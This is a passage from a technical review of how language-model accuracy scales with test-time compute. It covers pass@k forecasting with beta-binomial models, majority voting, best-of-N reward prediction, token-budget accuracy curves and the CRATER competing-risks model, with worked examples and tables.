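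For example, if success rates follow a Beta(0.5, 2) distribution, which is concentrated near zero, the average success rate is 0.20, but 15% of problems have a rate below 0.01 and about 5% have one below 0.001. A benchmark on which every problem has a success rate of exactly 0.20 has the same average but none of these very hard problems.

| Attempts per problem | Pass@k, rates spread as Beta(0.5, 2) | Pass@k, every rate 0.20 |
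|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 61% | 89% |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 96% | over 99.99% |

Both benchmarks report the same accuracy for a single attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for a given average, any spread in success rates lowers pass@k when $k$ is 2 or more, so the uniform benchmark is always the upper limit. Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into $1-(1-p)^k$ therefore overestimates pass@k if those rates vary.

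Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation of the power law. Let $f(p)$ be the density of success rates, so that the unsolved share after $k$ attempts is $\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$. For large $k$, only problems with $p$ around $1/k$ or smaller contribute much, and for these $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$. Suppose that near zero the density looks like $f(p) \approx C p^{\alpha-1}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $\alpha$. Substituting $u = kp$ moves $k$ outside the integral:

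$$1-\text{pass@}k \approx \int_0^\infty C p^{\alpha-1} e^{-kp}\,dp = \frac{C}{k^{\alpha}}\int_0^\infty u^{\alpha-1}e^{-u}\,du.$$

The integral on the right does not depend on $k$. It equals the gamma function $\Gamma(\alpha)$, so the unsolved share is about $C\,\Gamma(\alpha)/k^{\alpha}$. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $C = 0.75$, so the approximate unsolved share after 100 attempts is 13.3%. The exact figure is 13.2%.

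Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, an average that follows a power law must come from success rates with this shape near zero. The exponent $\alpha$ therefore depends only on the hardest problems in the benchmark. Halving the unsolved share takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts, which is 4 times as many if $\alpha = 0.5$ and 16 times as many if $\alpha = 0.25$.

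This suggests forecasting pass@k by estimating the distribution of success rates across problems and calculating the curve from it, instead of drawing a line through the measured values. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the problems into bins by measured success rate and fitted a distribution to the bins. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about ten times smaller than that of the usual line fit.

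### Forecasting from a small budget

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) study how to predict pass@k when $k$ is far larger than the number of samples it is practical to draw per problem. They find four faults in the most common method, log-log regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of measured pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and then extends the line to larger $k$.

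- Regression treats its data points as independent, but every pass@k estimate comes from the same samples. For a problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one $k$ determines the estimates at all the others.
- The points also differ greatly in precision. With 100 samples of a problem whose success rate is 1%, the estimate of pass@1 has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the estimate of pass@100 has one of 48 points. Ordinary regression gives both the same weight.
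- Some benchmarks do not follow a power law at all.
- Where a power law does hold, it may hold only for large $k$, beyond the range of the data.

The last fault is easy to underestimate. Suppose the share of problems unsolved after $k$ attempts is $0.8/k + 0.1/k^{0.2}$. The first term is larger at small $k$, and the second is larger at large $k$. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.4% of problems will be unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.6%.

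Kazdan and colleagues replace the line with a beta-binomial model. It assumes that each problem's success rate comes from a beta distribution with unknown parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that the attempts then succeed or fail at that rate. The probability of seeing $s_i$ successes in $b_i$ attempts at problem $i$ is

$$\Pr(s_i \mid b_i;\alpha,\beta) = \binom{b_i}{s_i}\frac{\mathrm{B}(s_i+\alpha,\; b_i-s_i+\beta)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)},$$

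where $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function. Multiplying these probabilities over all problems gives the likelihood, and the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the values that make it largest. The forecast then follows directly:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta+k)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

A problem with no successes in 10 attempts could have a success rate of zero or 5%, and an advantage of working with counts is that the likelihood allows for both. The binning method of Schaeffer and colleagues uses the measured rate instead. Kazdan and colleagues show that this method puts too many problems near zero, so its forecasts for large $k$ are too low.

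They also divide the samples unevenly between problems. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.25 from one of 0.75 hardly matters for pass@1000, since the model will solve both problems. They always give the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. As support, they show that the best allocation for a simpler estimator makes the number of attempts at a problem proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$. This expression peaks at $p = 1/(2k)$, or one success in 2,000 attempts when $k$ is 1,000. The beta-binomial model can use this uneven data because $b_i$ may differ between problems.

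Concentrating samples on hard problems helps most when a benchmark has many easy problems and a few very hard ones. In one constructed case, half the problems had a success rate of 0.3 and the other half were impossible, so coverage could never pass 50%. With equal sampling, the model could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones and overestimated coverage. If nearly all the problems are hard, the two sampling methods differ little.

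For their main test, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from datasets including MATH and CodeContests. They gave each method a small part of the record, predicted pass@k for $k$ from 10 to 1,000, and compared the predictions with the full-record values. In one comparison, each method had 10,000 samples in total, or about 78 per problem for a set of 128. Regression often predicted pass rates above 100%, so the researchers capped its predictions at 100% before calculating errors. The binning method consistently underestimated pass@k at large $k$. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across the models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and measurement) was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

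They plot the errors on real benchmarks without tabulating them, but give numbers for a synthetic test with 64 problems, 256 samples in total and $k = 1{,}000$.

| Method | Squared error, equal sampling | Squared error, sampling hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.000017 | 0.000006 |
| Binning | 0.030 | 0.0026 |

The square roots of these give typical errors of 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points for the beta-binomial model, compared with 17 and 5 points for binning. Most of the improvement came from the likelihood, and a smaller part came from the sampling. But the test favoured the new method because the synthetic success rates were uniform between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution is a beta distribution, so the model's main assumption was exactly right.

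The comparison is also a little unfair to regression. The line that Kazdan and colleagues describe makes pass@k itself a power of $k$, and any rising power of $k$ eventually exceeds 100%. Brown and colleagues' formula can't exceed 100% while $a$ is negative, so some of the regression's error may come from the choice of formula. The objections that the data points are dependent and unequally precise apply to fitting either formula.

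### What the samples leave undetermined

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that if an evaluation takes $n$ samples per problem, its success counts do not generally determine pass@k for any $k$ above $n$, however many problems it includes. For example, suppose a model always solves half the problems on one benchmark and never solves the rest, while on a second benchmark it has a 0.5 chance of solving each problem. Pass@1 is 50% on both, and with one attempt per problem ($n = 1$), the pooled results look the same. But pass@2 is 50% on the first benchmark and 75% on the second.

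With $n$ samples per problem, one can estimate the benchmark averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^n$, where $p$ is the probability of solving a given problem in one attempt. The probability that $k$ attempts all fail, $(1-p)^k$, expands into powers of $p$ up to $p^k$, and the data do not determine the averages of powers above $n$. Adding problems makes the estimates of the first $n$ averages more precise, but estimating higher ones requires more samples per problem. A beta-binomial forecast for $k > n$ therefore depends partly on the assumed beta shape.

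The range of pass@k values consistent with a small number of samples per problem varies widely. Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' 10,000 samples per problem to calculate the range that fewer samples would have left, assuming an unlimited supply of similar problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, pass@1000 was 93.3%. With 16 samples per problem, the counts would have been consistent with any value from 83.2% to 99.9%. With 64, the range shrank to between 93.2% and 93.4%. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on CodeContests, 16 samples left a range from 22.5% to 49.7%.

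They also fitted a beta-binomial model to the counts expected from 64 samples per problem and compared its forecasts with estimates from the full data.

| Benchmark and model | Pass@1000 from the full data | Beta-binomial forecast | Forecast failure rate ÷ estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 93.4% | 91.3% | 1.33 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97.0% | 95.7% | 1.43 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 31.9% | 27.7% | 1.06 |
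| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 99.79% | 99.999% | 0.005 |

These forecasts of the success rate are off by about four percentage points at most. They are less accurate as forecasts of the failure rate, and the one for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is wrong by a factor of about 200. One GSM8K problem had a success rate of 0.0013 while all the others were above 0.2, and no smooth beta curve has that shape. The GSM8K forecast is good enough for predicting the benchmark score, but useless for predicting how often the model will still fail after 1,000 tries. These fits used equal sampling, so they test the beta assumption but not Kazdan and colleagues' whole procedure.

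Even 10,000 samples per problem leave some uncertainty about pass@1000. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 problems had no correct sample. Treating their success rates as exactly zero gives a pass@1000 of 28.7%, about three percentage points lower than the figure in the table, which allows for small positive rates.

The ranking of models can also reverse as $k$ grows. *When Pass@$k$ Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with four versions trained further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. On 3,000 problems, one trained version was 23 points ahead of the original at a single attempt. All four fell behind the original between 178 and 234 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, where they trailed by 10 to 17 problems. An earlier run with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem showed the same reversal but was too small for the result to be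 statistically significant.

Pass@k also assumes that every problem gets the same number of attempts. Many users instead have one budget for many problems, and Meir and colleagues show that the number solved then depends on the order of attempts. If the model keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, it can spend most of the budget on one very hard problem. With $\alpha$ below 1, the number of problems solved this way grows only as the budget to the power $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ four times the budget solves about twice as many. If the model instead tries each problem once and then cycles through the unsolved ones, the number solved grows in proportion to the budget, as long as the supply of problems is large enough.

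### Having the right answer and choosing it

Pass@k equals accuracy only if the user can find the correct answer among the samples. Even for code, where answers can be tested automatically, the tests can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests. With such tests, $p$ is the chance that a sample passes, which is not quite the same as the chance that it is correct.

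When there is no checker, the simplest method is majority voting, which draws many samples and returns the most common final answer. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any other, even if it gets less than half. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is correct. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, pass@k approaches 100% while the accuracy of the vote approaches zero.

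Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 256 samples per problem from the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Coverage rose to 88%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the problems that voting solved were therefore ones the model usually got wrong, with its errors scattered over many different answers.

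Voting can become less accurate with more samples when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, a finding that *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits to Chen and colleagues (2024). Suppose all the questions have two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the rest. One vote gives 62.5% accuracy and three votes give 64.6%. With 11 votes, accuracy is down to 62.2%, and it continues to fall towards 50% as the votes on the hard questions settle on the wrong answer. A curve fitted to the results for one and three votes would wrongly predict further gains. A better method is to count how often each answer appears on each problem and calculate from those counts what larger votes would return.

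### Predicting best-of-N

The other common method, best-of-$N$, generates $N$ samples and keeps the one that gets the highest score from a second model, called a reward model. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) predicts that highest score from far fewer than $N$ samples.

Their method relies on the fact that the best of many samples nearly always comes from the upper tail of the scores, so the rest of the distribution can have any shape. They assume that the upper tail matches that of a normal distribution. Given $m$ scored samples for one prompt, the method keeps only the top part (the top tenth in their experiments) and calculates its mean and variance. Standard formulas then give the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the normal distribution whose tail would look like that. The last ingredient is $e_N$,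 the average size of the largest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The predicted best score is

$$\hat\mu + e_N\,\hat\sigma.$$ If $\hat\mu = 1$ and $\hat\sigma = 2$, the predicted best score rises from 4.1 to 6.0 and then to 7.5, with each tenfold increase adding less than the one before.

If the assumption about the tail holds, the main part of the error grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log N / m}$. Extending the forecast to a much larger $N$ therefore adds little error, and its accuracy depends mostly on $m$. The evidence for the assumption is encouraging but narrow. Li and colleagues examined 5,000 scores for each of two partly written answers to a competition problem. A normal curve fitted to the top 20% had an $R^2$ of 0.996 for one and 0.999 for the other, better than a curve fitted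 to all the scores. They checked nine more cases by eye, all from the same small model and reward model.

The forecasts helped allocate compute. Li and colleagues had the model write several openings of 100 tokens, predicted the best score each could lead to, and spent the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest prediction. With 500 samples for each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this method reached a total reward of 91.2, compared with 61.5 for choosing the opening with the highest average score.

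These forecasts predict the reward model's highest score, not accuracy, so they could be right at every $N$ while accuracy falls. Li and colleagues leave the effect of imperfect reward models to future work, and it could be large. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which the scores only approximate the truth. If the approximation is good, error falls steadily as the number of samples grows, but if it is poor, error rises again beyond an optimal number of samples because the search increasingly finds answers that the scorer overrates. Halder and Pehlevan also found an optimal number of samples in experiments on GSM8K with two small language models and a separate model as the judge.

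### Where attempts are not independent

Every pass@k formula above assumes that attempts at a problem are independent and have the same success rate. This is nearly true for ordinary repeated sampling. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of the same model with the same settings. After accounting for problem difficulty, they estimated the correlation between attempts at the same problem to be 0.0007.

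The independence assumption fails when attempts share something that can go wrong. Suppose an agent makes one plan and then carries it out ten times. The plan is sound 40% of the time, and each attempt based on a sound plan succeeds half the time. A single attempt therefore succeeds 20% of the time, and the formula for independent attempts predicts an 89% chance that at least one of the ten succeeds. The true figure is just under 40%, because every attempt based on a bad plan fails. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which one attempt affects the next, such as repairing a program after seeing its test results. These methods may do better or worse than independent attempts, and pass@1 alone isn't enough to predict which.

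Errors from different models can also be correlated. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For estimating an average, nine votes with that correlation carry about as much information as two independent ones.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that put the test cases for a single program into the pass@k formula as if each were a separate attempt. A program that passes nine of its ten tests would then get a pass@2 of 100%, although the model wrote only one program and it is wrong. The success rate also depends on the whole set-up, as Singh and Singh stress. If the prompt, the token budget or the answer-extraction script changes halfway through a run, the samples no longer share one $p$.

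## Predicting accuracy as reasoning gets longer

Anyone who knows a model's success rates can calculate how its accuracy changes with repeated attempts. No such calculation exists for a single attempt that runs longer, because every token depends on the ones before it. Researchers instead fit a formula with a plausible shape to measured accuracies and use it to predict accuracy at untested budgets. Formulas that give nearly the same accuracies at the measured budgets can give very different predictions at larger ones.

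### Four kinds of curve

In these formulas, $b$ is the number of tokens and $A$ is accuracy.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | $A = a + c\log_2 b$ | Starting level $a$, gain per doubling $c$ | Every doubling adds the same number of points, without limit |
| Saturating exponential | $A = A_{\max}(1-e^{-b/t})$ | Ceiling $A_{\max}$, token scale $t$ | Every extra thousand tokens closes the same share of the gap to the ceiling |
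| Power law to a ceiling | $A = A_{\max} - d\,b^{-\gamma}$ | Ceiling $A_{\max}$, size of the gap $d$, speed $\gamma$ | Every doubling closes the same share of the gap |
| Threshold, rise and decline | 0 up to $\tau$, then $\alpha(b-\tau)e^{-\beta(b-\tau)}$ | Threshold $\tau$, initial slope $\alpha$, rate of decay $\beta$ | A question needs a minimum length, and too much reasoning does harm |

An exponential and a power law with the same accuracy ceiling can approach it at very different rates. Suppose both have a ceiling of 80% and give 40% accuracy at 1,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, an exponential that halves the gap to the ceiling every 1,000 tokens reaches 79.7%, while a power law that shrinks the gap by a fifth with each doubling of tokens reaches 59.5%.

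The threshold formula comes from *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to divide a fixed supply of tokens among many questions. The formula describes a single question, and its value peaks at $\tau + 1/\beta$ tokens. With a threshold of 2,000 tokens and $\beta = 1/1{,}000$, the peak is at 3,000 tokens, and by 7,000 the value has dropped to 9% of the peak. Because the value can exceed 100%, Wan and colleagues treat it as a measure of "latent utility" rather than a probability of success.

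Their evidence for the decline is weaker than their evidence for the threshold. They drew 50 responses to each AIME 2024 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and grouped them by length. Short responses failed consistently, success rose sharply past a certain length, and the longest responses sometimes did worse. But this compares responses of different lengths, not different token limits. If a model finishes with the right answer at 3,000 tokens, raising its limit from 4,000 to 8,000 does not make that answer wrong. When Wan and colleagues varied the token limit instead, average accuracy on three benchmarks followed an S-shaped curve, almost flat at first, then steep, then flattening again. The declining part of the formula is more relevant to methods that force a model to continue.

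### How thresholds add up to a smooth curve

Average accuracy on a benchmark can rise smoothly with the token budget even if every problem has a sharp threshold. Suppose a model always solves a problem when the budget reaches a certain length and never solves it below that length. In a set of 100 problems, suppose 40 need at most 1,000 tokens, 8 more need up to 2,000, another 6 need up to 4,000, and another 5 need up to 8,000. Accuracy is then 40% at 1,000 tokens, 48% at 2,000, 54% at 4,000 and 59% at 8,000.

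Under this assumption, the compute curve is a running count of problems by the length they require, so each formula is a claim about those lengths. A log-linear curve means that as many problems need 4,000 to 8,000 tokens as need 1,000 to 2,000. An exponential curve means that very long solutions are rare, while a power law means they are much more common. The ceiling reflects problems the model can't solve at any length. A forecast for larger budgets requires knowing how many of the remaining problems need 20,000 tokens and how many the model can't solve at all, and measurements up to 8,000 tokens don't show this.

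Wan and colleagues used thresholds mainly to decide how to allocate tokens among questions. They trained a small model to predict solution length from the question, and used this prediction as the threshold. The other two parameters were the same for all questions. When tokens were scarce, their method achieved up to three times the accuracy of giving each question an equal share. This supports the idea that questions need different amounts of compute, but it does not test the formula's exact shape.

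### Curves that agree and then separate

Suppose a model's true accuracy is

$$A = 80 - 40\left(\frac{b}{1{,}000}\right)^{-0.322}$$

percent, and an evaluator measures it at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. A log-linear curve through the first and last points gains about 6.5 points per doubling. A saturating exponential also fits well if it has an extra constant, so that it does not have to start at zero: $A = 60.2 - 31.1e^{-b/2{,}250}$.

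| Tokens | True accuracy (power law) | Log-linear | Exponential with extra constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| 2,000 | 48.0% | 46.5% | 47.4% |
| 4,000 | 54.4% | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| 8,000 | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.3% |
| 16,000 | 63.6% | 66.0% | 60.2% |
| 64,000 | 69.5% | 79.0% | 60.2% |

Both alternatives stay within 1.5 points of the true accuracy at all four measured budgets. With 500 questions answered once each, every measurement would have a margin of error of about four points either way, so the evaluator could hardly tell the three curves apart. But at 64,000 tokens, their predictions span 19 points. The log-linear curve passes 100% at about 600,000 tokens.

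The data can still rule out the two-parameter exponential. It gives 53% at 2,000 tokens when drawn through the same end points, which is five points too high. To choose among the other three curves, one measurement at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens would be more useful than several more between 1,000 and 8,000.

### Leaving out one budget

Predicting a hidden measurement is a fairer test of a curve than how closely it fits the data. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) ran this test in *Think More or Read More?*, a study of how models should divide a token budget between reading and reasoning. They capped the responses of five open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) at seven lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The models answered 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). For each of the 20 pairs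 of model and benchmark, they held out the accuracy at one cap at a time, fitted each curve to the other six accuracies, and predicted the missing one.

The most accurate was the Hill curve, which a physiologist introduced in 1910 to describe how haemoglobin binds oxygen:

$$A(b) = A_{\max}\,\frac{b^{\kappa}}{b^{\kappa}+g_0^{\kappa}}.$$

Accuracy is half the ceiling when $b = g_0$, and $\kappa$ controls how abruptly it rises around that point. The Weibull curve adds a similar steepness parameter to the saturating exponential, and the Burr curve is a more flexible version of the Hill curve. The only constraint on the step curve is that accuracy never falls. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

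| Curve | Error on a missing cap | Error at 4,096 tokens, using caps up to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Burr | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Weibull | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Step curve | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| Power law | 11.7 | 6.9 |

The power law did badly because it rises most steeply at the start, whereas these models scored almost zero until the cap was long enough for an answer. This does not rule out power laws in general, because the flat start would not appear in an evaluation whose smallest cap already lets most responses finish. The comparison did not include a log-linear curve.

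The small errors in the last column show that the curves can predict accuracy once it has levelled off, but they are little evidence that the curves can predict a rise that is still under way. Nguyen and colleagues report median response lengths of between 254 and 490 tokens for two of the models on two benchmarks, and by 2,048 tokens there was little accuracy left to gain. Even the step curve, which just repeats its last value, predicted the result at 4,096 tokens almost perfectly.

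A close fit also did not guarantee a good prediction. The Hill curve explained at least 99% of the variation in accuracy for every model and benchmark ($R^2 \geq 0.99$), but its error on held-out caps ranged from 0.2 to 13.2 points. On CommonsenseQA, the fit for Qwen2.5-7B had an $R^2$ that rounded to 1.000 but a held-out error of 8.3 points. The fitted curve rises from about 0.1% at 128 tokens to 48% at 256 and 80% at 512. Without the measurement at 256, the remaining data show that accuracy rises between 128 and 512 tokens, but give little indication of where. Across the five models, the average error was 8.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.7 on MATH-500, where accuracy generally rose more gradually and several caps fell within the rise. A sweep should therefore include extra budgets where accuracy changes fastest.

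The fitted midpoint $g_0$ was also close to the model's median response length. For Qwen2.5-7B, $g_0$ was 256 tokens on GSM8K, where the median response was 264 tokens, and 437 on MMLU-Pro, where the median was 490. So these curves mostly measure how many responses finish, and only indirectly how much a model gains by reasoning longer.

Token caps can greatly reduce accuracy even on trivial problems. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks such as adding and sorting numbers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning models' accuracy fell from 72% to 44%. Yet on the same kinds of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o-series models were no more accurate at a higher effort setting. The models differ, so this is not a direct comparison, but it shows why a steep accuracy curve for token caps does not imply a steep curve for effort.

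### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

Some forecasts have to cover longer reasoning and more attempts at once. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing*, propose an algorithm for a model that writes $N$ answers of average length $T$ and takes a majority vote. It relies on the gap $\Delta_T$, which is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most common wrong one. In their simplified mathematical model, the chance that the vote fails is at most a constant times $e^{-N\Delta_T^2/2}$, provided the gap is positive. They assume that real models behave in a similar way:

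$$\Delta_T \approx \gamma - \kappa e^{-\mu T}, \qquad A(T,N) \approx \alpha_N - \beta_N e^{-\Delta_T^2 N/2}.$$

Because the gap is squared, longer reasoning can greatly reduce the number of answers needed for voting. If it doubles the gap from 0.2 to 0.4, the exponential term is as small with 10 answers as it was with 40.

The algorithm estimates the constants in four steps.

1. Measure single-answer accuracy at several short lengths and fit a saturating exponential. This gives $\mu$, the speed at which longer reasoning helps.
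2. At two of those lengths, measure accuracy for several values of $N$. How quickly voting improves accuracy gives $\Delta_T$ at each length.
3. Use the two gaps and $\mu$ to solve for $\gamma$ and $\kappa$, which gives the gap at any other length.
4. For the desired $N$, use the accuracies at the same two lengths to find $\alpha_N$ and $\beta_N$. Then calculate accuracy for longer answers.

Chen and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and on 309 of the easiest problems in MATH, all with whole-number answers. They asked for different lengths in the prompt and recorded how many tokens the model actually used. They report that the algorithm successfully predicted accuracy at higher compute, but they show this only in a plot and give no numerical error. They also tested only one fairly small model, on easy problems. The method assumes accuracy approaches a ceiling exponentially,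 so if the true curve resembles the power law in the example above, the method will underestimate accuracy for much longer reasoning.

### Predicting when to stop

Instead of the whole curve, a user may only want to know when further compute stops being worthwhile. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, derive such a stopping point for models that answer a question and then reconsider their answer in further rounds. If each round turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $p$, accuracy after $N$ rounds is

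$$F(N) = F_{\max}\left[1-(1-p)^N\right],$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the ceiling. This is the saturating exponential again, counted in rounds instead of tokens. One more round adds $F_{\max}\,p\,(1-p)^N$, which falls below a chosen minimum gain $\varepsilon$ at about

$$N^* = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(\varepsilon/(F_{\max}\,p)\right)}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil.$$

With a ceiling of 80%, $p = 0.3$ and a minimum gain of one point, $N^*$ is 9. The same formula applies to parallel attempts, where $p$ is each attempt's success rate.

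Wang and colleagues tested two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, and report that the bounds matched the plateaus they observed. Using the formula in advance is harder because it requires an estimate of $F_{\max}$. They suggest getting one by running the model with a very large $N$ on a validation set. This long run is an upfront expense, but it can still save money if many similar questions follow.

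The derivation for successive rounds also assumes that a model never abandons a right answer. In the s1 outputs that Wu examined, the answer to one problem kept changing as the reasoning continued. Suppose the model corrects 30% of its wrong answers in each round but abandons 10% of its right ones. Accuracy then levels off at $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 75\%$, and the gain per round falls below one point after seven rounds. The curve is still exponential, but $p$ alone no longer determines how quickly it flattens. Wang and colleagues also use one value of $p$ for all problems, a simplification they acknowledge. As with repeated attempts, a few very hard problems can keep the curve rising long after the formula predicts a plateau.

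### Correct, incorrect and unfinished

A more detailed approach models when responses finish. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) introduces CRATER, which uses the idea of competing risks from medical statistics. In a study of patients, death from heart disease and death from cancer are competing risks because each patient can die of only one. In CRATER, the competing events are finishing with a correct answer and finishing with an incorrect one.

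Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with three responses by Qwen3-8B to one problem, which asks for the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$. One response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic mistake and finished with 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing 43 when it hit the 4,096-token cap. Statisticians call the unfinished response right-censored because its full length is known only to exceed 4,096 tokens. The answer it would have given is also unknown.

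CRATER describes the process with two hazards. The correct-completion hazard $h_1$ is the rate at which responses that are still unfinished finish correctly. The incorrect-completion hazard $h_2$ is the corresponding rate for wrong answers. Both change as the response gets longer. The probability that a response is still unfinished at budget $b$ is

$$S(b) = \exp\left(-\int_0^b \left[h_1(u)+h_2(u)\right]du\right),$$

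and the probability that it has finished correctly is

$$F_1(b) = \int_0^b S(u)\,h_1(u)\,du.$$

The same integral with $h_2$ gives $F_2(b)$, the probability of finishing with an incorrect answer, and the three probabilities add up to one. $F_1(b)$ is the ordinary compute curve for a token cap, with unfinished responses counted as failures.

An invented example with 100 responses shows how this works. In the first 1,000 tokens, 40% of the responses finish correctly and 10% incorrectly. Of those still unfinished, 30% finish correctly and 20% incorrectly in the next 1,000 tokens. Of those unfinished after 2,000 tokens, 20% finish correctly and 40% incorrectly in the next 1,000.

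| Budget | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| 2,000 tokens | 55 | 20 | 25 | 73% |
| 3,000 tokens | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% |

The number of correct answers rises from 40 to 60, but accuracy among finished responses falls from 80% to 67%. Accuracy falls because larger budgets give slower responses time to finish, and these are less often right. No response has got worse, but an evaluator who discarded the unfinished ones would conclude that a larger budget makes the model worse. A similar difference between response length and compute budget appears in the invented test of easy and hard questions.

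### Fitting CRATER to real responses

Jiang and colleagues had ten models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families answer each of 2,787 MATH questions ten times, which produced 278,700 responses. They used 1,400 of the questions to fit CRATER and the other 1,387 to test it.

The hazards for a question depend on its text, a general time trend, and adjustments for each model and type of outcome. A language model turns the question into 4,096 numbers, which a statistical method reduces to the ten most closely related to the question's subject and difficulty. This step does not require a response, so CRATER can make a prediction for a new question before any model answers it. To fit the hazards, CRATER uses when each finished response ended and whether it was right. For an unfinished response, it uses the fact that the response had not finished by 4,096 tokens.

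For all ten models, the correct-completion hazard rose early and then fell. Correct answers continue to accumulate after the peak, so the best budget is not necessarily there. The models failed in different ways. On the test questions, with a cap of 4,096 tokens, 77.9% of Qwen2.5-14B's responses were correct, 21.9% were wrong and 0.2% hit the cap. For Qwen3.5-9B, 88.2% were correct, 2.1% were wrong and 9.7% hit the cap. A higher cap could therefore add at most 0.2 points to the first model's accuracy and 9.7 points to the second's, a difference that can't be inferred from their accuracies alone.

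If a model does not know its cap, one set of runs at the largest cap should be enough to measure this kind of compute curve. A lower cap should only cut the same responses off earlier, so accuracy at every smaller cap can be calculated from the length and result of each response. This does not work for effort settings or forced early answers, which change what the model writes.

### Predicting pass@k at different budgets

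CRATER's $F_1(b)$ is the predicted chance that one attempt succeeds within the budget $b$. Putting this prediction directly into $1-(1-p)^k$ gave poor forecasts for repeated attempts. At 512 tokens, CRATER predicted an average success rate of 39.9% for one attempt, close to the measured 38.5%, but the formula predicted a pass@10 of 90.1%, compared with a measured 51.4%. As when it is applied to a benchmark average, the formula doesn't account for the variation in true success rates.

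Jiang and colleagues corrected for it by adding a beta-binomial model like the one Kazdan and colleagues use. Each prediction sets the mean of a distribution of possible success rates. The correction adds three parameters for each language model. They fitted these parameters to the results on the training questions and applied them to the test questions.

| Budget per attempt | Measured pass@10 | Direct formula | With beta-binomial correction |
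|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 0.4% | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| 256 tokens | 10.5% | 40.6% | 10.3% |
| 512 tokens | 51.4% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 83.8% | 99.3% | 84.2% |
| 2,048 tokens | 93.8% | 99.8% | 92.3% |
| 4,096 tokens | 95.8% | 99.9% | 93.9% |

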